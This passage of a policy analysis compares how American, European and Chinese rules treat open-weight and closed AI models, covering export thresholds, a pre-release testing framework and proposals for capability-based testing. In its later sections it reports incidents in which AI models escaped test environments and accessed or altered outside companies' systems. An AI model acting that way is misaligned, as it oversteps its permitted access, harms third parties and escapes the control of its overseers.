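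The Bureau's reason for exempting weaker closed models is that nobody would bother to steal them. This is convincing if the control is meant to keep a capability out of an adversary's hands, because requiring a licence for a weaker model cannot do that once a stronger one is on a public website. It is less convincing if models with similar compute have different strengths. A closed model trained mainly on biological data could be worth stealing even if a larger open model wrote better software, and a threshold based on total compute would miss the difference.

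Also, the argument only explains why the government should stop controlling model B once a stronger model has been openly released. The case for allowing that release depended entirely on the judgement about costs and benefits.

### Who could raise the threshold

A developer of any nationality, whether in Hangzhou, Paris or California, could have raised the American threshold by publishing a large enough model. The licence requirement covered all countries, so the higher threshold would have applied to exports to all of them. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, an American company could have sent its closed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP model to China without a licence under 4E091. The Bureau would have seen little harm in this, since China would already have had the better model.

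The same rule tightened controls on the advanced chips that a Chinese developer would have needed for such a training run. These controls therefore also helped keep the weight threshold unchanged.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the threshold could fall again only if the Bureau rewrote the rule. A private company in any country could have made a lasting change to American export policy without consulting any official.

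An exporter would also have needed to know C_open, which may have been the hardest part in practice, because a foreign publisher had no duty under the rule to disclose how many training tokens it had used. Suppose a developer published a dense model with 400 billion parameters, and outsiders thought it had seen between 50 and 100 trillion tokens. The estimate would run from

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

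to twice that, 2.4 × 10^26. The owner of model B, at 1.5 × 10^26, could not have told whether it needed a licence.

A model's total parameter count alone would not have shown whether it passed the threshold. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 6 trillion training tokens. A model of the same size that used only 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 167 trillion. As open models grew, whether they passed the threshold would have depended more on details that only their developers knew.

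### What became of the rule

The rule's adjustable threshold was never changed. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it.

The announcement did not repeal the regulation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security put a separate rule, titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", on its 2025 regulatory agenda. The instruction not to enforce the regulation had already ended its practical effect on companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks its copy of the original regulation as defunct.

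The design therefore has no track record. No exporter had to estimate C_open, and no developer is known to have timed a release around the threshold. The government still sought to control closed weights, and in June 2026 it issued what Tech Brew calls an "abrupt export control order" on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Such an order names particular models and doesn't need a general threshold, so an open release by another company would not automatically end it.

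### The June 2026 order and the testing framework

The Trump administration's next policy to distinguish open from closed models concerned testing. Biden's 2023 executive order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026), and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order directing officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models", so that officials could evaluate the models' cyber capabilities before release.

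The order left the most important decision, which models are covered, to the director of the National Security Agency. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order allows the benchmarking process behind that decision to be classified, while *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that the order requires it.

Officials previewed the finished framework at the White House on 4 August for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not publish it. What outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings, and their accounts agree on the basic procedure:

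- The developer of a covered model can submit it for up to 30 days before release.
- It should submit a version as close to the finished product as possible, not an early checkpoint.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company limits its own employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

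Participation is voluntary, but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives saw skipping the review as risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework. A closed developer that takes part can lose up to a month of sales and internal use, while an exempt open developer can publish as soon as its model is ready.

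### What "state of the art" means

According to Axios' sources, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. Ramkumar's sources said the relevant capabilities were in cybersecurity and hacking, and that officials would judge them from performance benchmarks. A model that is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

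None of the accounts gives a score or names a benchmark. Ramkumar's sources expected the definition to cover the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit theirs. They also warned that a developer and the White House could read the definition differently.

This approach avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold but is less predictable. A developer cannot know whether the framework covers a model until the finished model has been tested, and may not be able to run the tests itself if the benchmarks are classified.

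It is also unclear whether "state of the art" means a fixed level or a comparison with the best current models. This matters little while the framework exempts open models, but it would matter a lot if officials decided to include strong ones. For example, the best closed model might score 80 on a hacking benchmark this year and the best open model 65, with the scores rising to 95 and 85 a year later. The open model would then need a review if the threshold were fixed at 80, but not if officials compared it with the best current model. It would avoid review in the second case despite being better at hacking than the closed model they reviewed the year before.

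### Conflicting accounts of the open-weight exemption

All accounts of the August briefing agree that the framework left out American open-weight models, but they differ on whether the exemption is limited to American models and on whether officials can later call in an exempt model.

Reports differ on whether the exemption is limited to American models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models and mention no restriction to American models. Axios also describes open models as excluded, without qualification. Ramkumar, and later Hess, describe an exemption for open models made by US companies.

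The difference may have little practical effect on the review. In Ramkumar's account, only makers of closed American models have anything to submit, so a Chinese open-weight model is outside the framework whether or not the exemption mentions it. The narrower wording would mainly avoid suggesting that the US government had cleared Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models. The framework depends on cooperation between the government and the developer, so any restriction on Chinese models would have to come from some other policy.

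Accounts of whether exempt models could face review later are harder to reconcile. Axios reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models exempt at first might need review if they later achieved a breakthrough in capability.

Both could be true if Xinhua's sources meant future versions, because officials could ask to test a developer's next model before release and still leave the published one alone. If the sources meant the published model, a review could inform the government about a danger but could not keep the model from people who already had copies.

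The position also began to shift almost at once. At the 4 August meeting, officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The American exemption would then have a ceiling, like the EU's, but based on capability instead of compute.

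It is unclear whether the administration carried out this plan. The mid-August report described only an intention, and the administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption is therefore best treated as the last confirmed position, which officials were preparing to narrow.

Even the meaning of "open" is uncertain. The European Commission wrote pages on which licences qualify, but no account of the American framework mentions a licence test. The accounts also don't explain what happens if a company first sells hosted access to a model and publishes the weights a few months later. The model would be closed at the time of the review. If a promise to publish were enough for the exemption, a developer could avoid the review and then decide not to publish.

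Nolan reports that some open-weight companies do not know whether they could volunteer for a review. A few worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Critics of the exemption object that it leaves out the models officials most need to examine. Bills in Congress would replace the voluntary system with a statutory one.

The administration has not publicly explained the exemption. It fits the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which supports the use of open-source AI, and it came eleven days after the industry letter defending open weights. It fits less well with NTIA's 2024 advice that the government gather evidence about open-weight models, by compelling audits if appropriate, before choosing a policy. Pre-release tests would have supplied some of that evidence.

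### The September accord and its auditors

In late September 2026, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, oversees how the companies carry it out.

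On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of 2026, each company should have set up its own team and engaged an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

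These commitments apply to companies rather than to types of model, so they cover some open developers. Nvidia, one of the six signatories, is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and the quoted wording does not exclude those models from the auditor's work. The commitments do not cover companies that publish weights but have not signed. Microsoft, which published the industry letter, has not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

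The same Nvidia model could therefore be exempt from government testing before release and still be subject to a private auditor hired by Nvidia. How much the audit adds depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor that reviews testing and security before publication can do much the same job for open and closed models. But one aim of the accord's internal controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and a developer cannot monitor that once an open model is running on other people's computers.

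In October, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This instruction raises the same difficulty. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations included open-weight security among the priorities he set out for the task force.

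### China: rules for services and a scholars' proposal

China regulates generative AI mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, including through a programming interface. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public.

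The Measures contain no special rules for open-source models, either lighter or stricter. A developer that only publishes weights can argue that it has no duties under the Measures because it offers no generative AI service, but the text is unclear on this. A company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot is clearly a provider and must follow the rules on content, training data and personal information. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

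Many Chinese open-weight developers, including Moonshot AI, also run public chatbots. Their chatbots are subject to the same duties as those of competitors with closed models. Any relief goes to laboratories that publish a model and let others run the services.

This differs from the EU's approach, in which a model's developer has duties even if it never builds a product. It puts the duty on the party that can see how people use the model. Its weakness is that it may leave no one with a duty to test the weights before publication, and people outside China can download them without using any service that the Measures cover.

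More recent Chinese rules follow this pattern. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, whatever the licence of the underlying model. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and calls for better risk monitoring and ethical standards, but does not create separate rules for open models.

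China has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but academics wrote the detailed drafts that foreign readers usually encounter. The best known is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It has numbered articles like a bill, but no legal force.

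Under the 2024 version of that proposal, someone who provided code modules for AI development free and as open source would not be legally liable if they clearly explained the modules' functions and risks. Someone who provided a free, open-source AI system could have their liability reduced or removed if they showed that they had a compliance system in line with national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

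The exemption proposed by the Chinese scholars, like the EU's, applies only if the developer gives the model away. But to qualify, the developer would also have to document its safety work, whereas the EU's exemption removes documentation duties. Under the American testing framework, as officials presented it in August, a developer only had to publish the weights to be exempt.

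## The case for lighter requirements

These exemptions are all based on the view that publishing weights benefits the public and that the law should not discourage it. The best-known recent statement of that view is the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, and the total had reached 235 by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position on 27 July.

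Signing the letter did not commit a company to much. OpenAI signed it, even though two days before its release Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly opposed to open-model advocates. Many other signatories would profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and the longer list of signatories includes Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host them for customers.

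The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but conclude that the government should not ban them. A ban would go much further than anything in the EU's AI Act or the American testing framework, and someone who opposes one can still want developers to test their models before publishing them.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

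The federal government had considered most of these arguments two years earlier. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights, and the department's agency NTIA received 332 comments. Many strongly supported open models, according to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024).

In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA considered restricting, monitoring or promoting open weights, and recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It also worried that an early ban would stop researchers from gathering more.

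NTIA counted only marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open models add beyond closed models and other tools. For decisions about future releases, it also compared them with the open models already available. Advocates of openness often apply this test to risks and forget that NTIA also applied it to benefits. If a closed model serves a customer just as well at the same price, an open model adds no marginal benefit for them.

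Both sides can find support in NTIA's report. The agency opposed restrictions at the time, but warned that the existence of unsafe closed models does not make it wise to release an equally unsafe open one. It also recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and that the results be public where possible. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with exempting open models from testing.

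The report is also a judgement about the models of 2024, when American open models were weaker than the best closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models took to catch up, because officials have that long to prepare. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed. Kimi K3 ranked third at release on a widely used index of model performance, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (Taboga, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

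### Published weights as a form of disclosure

Lawmakers require documentation so that people outside the company can find out what a model does. Supporters of lighter rules say much of this paperwork is redundant when anyone can download the model and try it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that anyone, including a government evaluator, can examine and benchmark published weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also contrasts open models with closed ones, whose inner workings only the developer's staff can examine. EU legislators based their exemption partly on this argument.

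The argument for lighter documentation requirements works only if publication reveals what the documents would have contained. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing but not enough for exhaustive testing, which also requires the data and source code.

Developers could publish the missing information voluntarily, and some do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build and release their main models and track their use. The five companies whose main model was open outscored the other eight in every area, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

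Open developers' lead in disclosure comes from two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81 out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. That is somewhat below the average for the eight closed developers, which works out to about 35 given the mean of about 41 for all 13 companies.

Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Even AI21 Labs, which published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, did not publish one in 2025. A company that fine-tunes an open model may need to know the model's training compute to work out whether it has become a provider under EU law.

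The index measures what companies state publicly, so it understates how much an outsider can learn by experimenting with an open model. It does show that developers who publish a model's weights do not reliably publish other information about the model.

### Fixed costs and low revenue

Documenting and testing a model costs roughly the same however much the model earns. Open developers often earn little from a release, so compliance takes a larger share of their income and may discourage some from publishing.

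Developers of open-weight models have low revenue because any company with suitable servers can offer a model to customers once its weights are public. If the developer charges much more than the cost of renting the chips, customers can go to a cheaper host. Taboga describes this limit on prices for R1, the model that DeepSeek published in January 2025.

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue measured the difference in revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers buy access to many models. Closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, as Nagle reports in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. For the same amount of usage, closed models therefore brought in

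(96 / 80) ÷ (4 / 20) = 6

times as much as open ones. The remaining 4% of revenue goes to the companies that host the open models, which need not include their developers. The figures cover only one marketplace and leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, but those users don't pay the developer either.

Suppose complying with a rule costs $2 million per model. A closed developer with $400 million in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while an open developer that earned $4 million from support contracts would spend 50%.

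But many open developers are large companies. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) lists Alibaba, Google, Meta and xAI among the organisations that publish models or other components. Atkinson, who has also worked for a smaller developer as a lawyer at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, would limit any exemption to genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Taboga cites an estimate that the computing for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million, and the hypothetical $2 million would add only about 1% to that.

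Publishing weights doesn't always force a company to sell cheaply. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Soon after the release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

Judging by share prices, the cost argument appears to fit specialist developers better than conglomerates. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI (Z.ai), an open-weight developer, fell 35%, and those in its rival MiniMax fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. Taboga cautions that other news was moving markets on the same days, so the release may not have caused these falls. Still, they are consistent with his explanation that companies with other products to sell can better withstand a new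 free competitor.

Compliance costs are therefore a better reason to exempt small developers than to exempt open ones. An exemption based on revenue would help small closed start-ups, which face the same costs, but not large open-weight developers such as Alibaba. High compute thresholds already spare most small developers, because few of them can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

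### Benefits that the developer does not capture

The letter's signatories mainly argue that releasing an open-weight model benefits people other than its developer. Start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one. Cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers compete to run it and build on it. Customers can keep their data private and change supplier without losing what they have built.

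The Open Source Initiative adds that a company can keep using one version of an open model, audit it and run it with no internet connection. Brookings gives the example of a rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a data centre. NTIA also saw a benefit in open models giving product makers more choice, because if thousands of products depend on the same few models, they share the same faults.

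Economists call these benefits positive externalities. The developer is not paid for most of them, so it tends to publish less than would be best for society, and the cost of meeting legal duties may make it publish even less.

Economists Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where it made sense. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run. Most customers have not switched. Much of the saving would come out of closed developers' revenue, so society as a whole would gain less than $25 billion.

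Developers capture some of the benefit of openness. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* argues that openness leaks knowledge to rivals but can help the developer improve its next model and attract more demand later. NTIA was less sure that openness helps developers improve their models, because open developers generally do not see the feedback and usage records that closed developers learn from.

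The benefit to competition also has limits. NTIA warned that open weights can make a market look more diverse than it is if a few companies still control the computing power, data and talent. A large company might also publish a model to drive out competitors. Taboga argues that open weights move profits between companies instead of eliminating them, because customers also pay for reliable service, integration and trust. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve all the new subscribers. Atkinson finds little empirical evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones.

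Some supporters worry more about how regulation affects competition. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from new competitors. Brookings warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. These concerns are a good reason not to regulate open models more strictly than closed ones. They are less persuasive against a testing rule for all models above a high level of capability, because the largest closed developers would usually have to comply first.

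Even if the public benefit is large, a waiver is a poor way to reward developers for it. A waiver saves the developer the cost of compliance, which doesn't depend on how much the public gains. It may save the developer of a model that nobody uses as much as the developer of one that runs in a thousand hospitals. Waiving a safety test also saves the developer more when the test is more expensive, and the most dangerous models may well need the most expensive tests.

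A subsidy can reward a useful release without dropping the test. NTIA suggested subsidies for open models and pointed to the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. The letter's signatories also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. But subsidies cost public money, and officials have to choose who receives it. A waiver costs the treasury nothing and applies automatically, which probably explains some of its appeal to lawmakers.

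### Flaws that outsiders can find

The developer of a closed model may overlook a fault in it, or find the fault and not disclose it. The letter's signatories warn that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that a large community of researchers will find more faults in an open model and develop better safeguards.

Outsiders can test closed models by sending them questions, but access to a model's weights allows other kinds of research. Researchers can study the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Atkinson opposes a general exemption but accepts that open models help researchers reproduce and control experiments and study internal workings. NTIA gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which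 people's ratings of a model's answers guide its behaviour. OpenAI, a closed developer, introduced the method, but Meta's release of Llama 2 let many other researchers study it.

The signatories compare this with open-source software, where outside programmers have found and fixed many faults. The comparison is weaker for fixes. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and send in a correction, but researchers have to find a model's faults by experiment because nobody can read them directly from billions of weights. The developer then usually has to train the model further to correct them, and every user has to switch to the new version. Outside scrutiny may therefore improve the next model more than the copies already in use.

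If researchers first get the weights on the day of release, so does everyone else, including people who want to misuse them. Testing before release can catch a fault while the developer can still withhold the model. Developers can give vetted researchers the weights first and publish them later. This would allow outside scrutiny before the release became irreversible, although fewer people would take part than after a public release.

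### Which duties the arguments reach

The arguments for lighter treatment do not all support the same exemption.

| Argument | Duties it counts against | Duties it does not remove the need for |
|---|---|---|
| Publication already informs people | Describing a model's architecture and use when the developer has published that information | Reporting training data, compute and test results; testing before release |
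| Open developers cannot carry fixed costs | Expensive duties on small developers, open or closed | The same duties on large developers |
| Other people receive the benefits | Bans, and duties whose cost would stop a valuable release | Affordable testing and documentation |
| Outsiders find flaws | Some of the developer's own testing after release | Testing before release |

The EU's documentation exemption fits the first argument fairly well, except that it also covers test results, which outsiders cannot reconstruct. The EU denies the exemption to models with systemic risk, so it does not use an argument about paperwork to excuse the most capable models from safety duties.

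The American testing framework is harder to defend on these grounds. As officials presented it in August 2026, it excused open models from pre-release testing, which only the arguments about cost and public benefit could support. Developers of state-of-the-art models are rarely small. The framework could delay a release by up to 30 days, but if an open developer earns little from a release, it would lose few sales, and the delay would matter more to the people waiting to use the model.

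Some opponents of regulation still accept some requirements. An August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner rejects any requirement for federal permission to publish weights, and rejects indefinite liability for what strangers build with them, but accepts that the government should require transparency about serious security incidents. The Open Source Initiative wants governments to label and evaluate open models instead of excluding them. The August framework left out evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that a plan to publish weights is no reason to skip the tests a closed model would undergo.

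### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to encourage open releases without waiving safety checks. The proposal starts from the leading American laboratories' request that Congress grant them an antitrust safe harbor. This legal provision would protect them from liability under competition law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation by Chinese companies.

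The three authors would grant the request on the condition that any laboratory using the safe harbor publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratory could keep its most advanced model closed. Other companies could host the open versions, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of computing, as it already does for Chinese open models.

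The schedule matters because American open releases have been occasional and voluntary. A company choosing a model to build on for several years can't count on a successor, and the Manhattan Institute considers this uncertainty a main reason developers choose Chinese models. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

An automatic exemption excuses a developer from a safety duty for publishing a model's weights, even if it would have published them anyway. The bargain instead offers a laboratory antitrust relief, and in return the laboratory must pass a safety evaluation and keep publishing. It could not release a version that failed the evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also makes openness depend on evidence that developers can mitigate the risks, but it does not offer antitrust relief in return.

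*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal, which would require large laboratories to publish small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest closed models and distilled from them. Outside researchers could use the small models to study safety problems that the large ones may share. But the small models might be too weak to compete with Chinese ones, and the Manhattan Institute wants releases that companies would choose for their products.

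Whether laboratories would accept the bargain depends on how much they need the safe harbor. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked contributors whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate new releases for safety. One answer it suggested was that they need no exemption, because existing antitrust principles can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. If existing law lets laboratories share information about attacks, they have little reason to give away valuable models in exchange for permission to do so. The safe harbor would be more useful to them if it covered agreements that existing law might forbid, such as a joint slowdown in development, but Congress would then run a greater risk of harming competition.

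The politics are also unfavourable. The laboratories have asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Manhattan Institute's condition would partly address that criticism, because the laboratories would have to supply their competitors with models in return. Much would depend on how Congress defined a "capable" version. A laboratory could satisfy a loose definition with models too weak to threaten its own sales, but it might forgo the safe harbor if the definition were strict.

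## The case for equal or stricter requirements

The Manhattan Institute would offer laboratories antitrust relief in return for safety evaluations. Supporters of equal treatment would require these evaluations for any model, open or closed, that is capable enough to be dangerous. Others argue that a developer who plans to publish weights should have stricter duties than one who doesn't, because nobody can undo the release.

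### Testing by capability

Dario Amodei argued for treating open and closed models equally in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter. He rejected a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing weights has little to do with that danger, since the government could train its model in secret. He worries less, but still worries, that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may pose a higher risk of both. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the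 attackers.

He instead proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with weaker models exempt. The results would show whether open models are riskier.

The letter's signatories expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Tests can settle only part of this disagreement, because they can measure how much a model helps a person make a pathogen but not how fast vaccine makers and hospitals would respond.

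Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reached a similar position in an August 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press. He argues that the ordinary use of any highly capable model creates foreseeable risks, and that the developer should have to reduce them whether or not it publishes the weights. He would ban a model that fails its tests, whereas Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen to such a model.

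MacCarthy's main example is a pair of Meta models. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to customers. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and the American testing framework that officials had just presented left out open models. MacCarthy saw no sense in excusing version 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 would face, since 1.2 might attack outside systems in the same way.

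Meta went ahead with the release on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

The example illustrates the principle better than it shows what the framework did. Version 1.1 came out before officials had presented the framework, and people familiar with the plans thought Meta might not have to submit its models.

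Equal treatment may also be easier to defend in court. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that regulators generally care about foreseeable risk, capability and the likelihood of harm rather than how a company licenses its product. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which closed OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Extra duties that applied only to open models would not have prevented the incident.

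### Whether the same test is an equal burden

A law that requires "the same test" for open and closed models must specify whether testers examine the model alone or with its safeguards. A closed developer sells its model together with filters, account checks and monitoring. Suppose two models are equally good at explaining how to grow a pathogen. If the test includes the filters, the closed model may pass and the open one fail, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. If the test covers only the models themselves, both fail, even though the closed developer's controls may work.

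Some critics consider testing an open model pointless because an attacker can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. That is a fair defence of safeguards, but testing the intact model would still reveal little about the version an attacker would use.

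Developers of open-weight models need to test more than developers of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, recommends that they use the established methods for closed models and run additional tests, because others can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. Tse and colleagues would judge a closed model in the form its provider intends to run, but an open one in the most dangerous form that a well-resourced group could make from its weights.

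Few developers voluntarily follow the four evaluation practices for open models proposed in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

The same duty can thus cost an open developer more than a closed one, even before accounting for the open developer's lower revenue. On its blog, CaseMark asks who would define "sufficiently capable", run the tests and pay for them, and worries about research groups that can't afford a six-figure evaluation before each release.

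Amodei's exemption for weaker models would cover many of these groups, but not all. A small team that fine-tunes a frontier open model could exceed the capability threshold without having a frontier developer's budget. Lawmakers could let the team rely on the original developer's tests and examine only what it changed, much as the European Commission limits a modifier's documentation to its own changes.

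A further safeguard would be to check whether each required test is proportionate to the burden it places on developers, including computing, staff effort and disruption to the release. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a three-step method for doing this. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the paper.

### Stricter rules for releases that nobody can undo

Supporters of stricter treatment disagree about what should follow from the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

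The lower danger threshold that Tse and colleagues propose for open models also reflects who gets access. A hosted service can refuse some customers, but a published model is available to everyone at once. Most people could not remove its safeguards themselves, but a skilled team can do so and publish the result for everyone else.

Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone and should suspend the release of those in the red zone. The framework treats open models differently from closed ones mainly in the yellow zone, where risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. The usual precautions require the developer to host the model, so an open developer should instead withhold the weights for a time or give them only to approved users. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first. Other users then got hosted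 access, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations.

The lower threshold would be hard to write into law. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement based partly on how well society can withstand attacks, so the same model might be acceptable in one year or country but not in another. They also apply the argument only to misuse and accidents, and they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes an AI system more likely to escape human control.

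Others would rule out some releases entirely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. It also warns that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than the developer's tests showed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep its top tier of systems closed but allow open release in the two tiers below, to preserve the benefits for research, local use and competition.

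In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels put the burden of proof on the developer. For frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but would be useful to science, they suggest giving the weights only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Writing in July 2025, they accept that open models had not caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but they do not take this as evidence of safety because capabilities were advancing so quickly. They also think some future models may never be safe enough to release openly.

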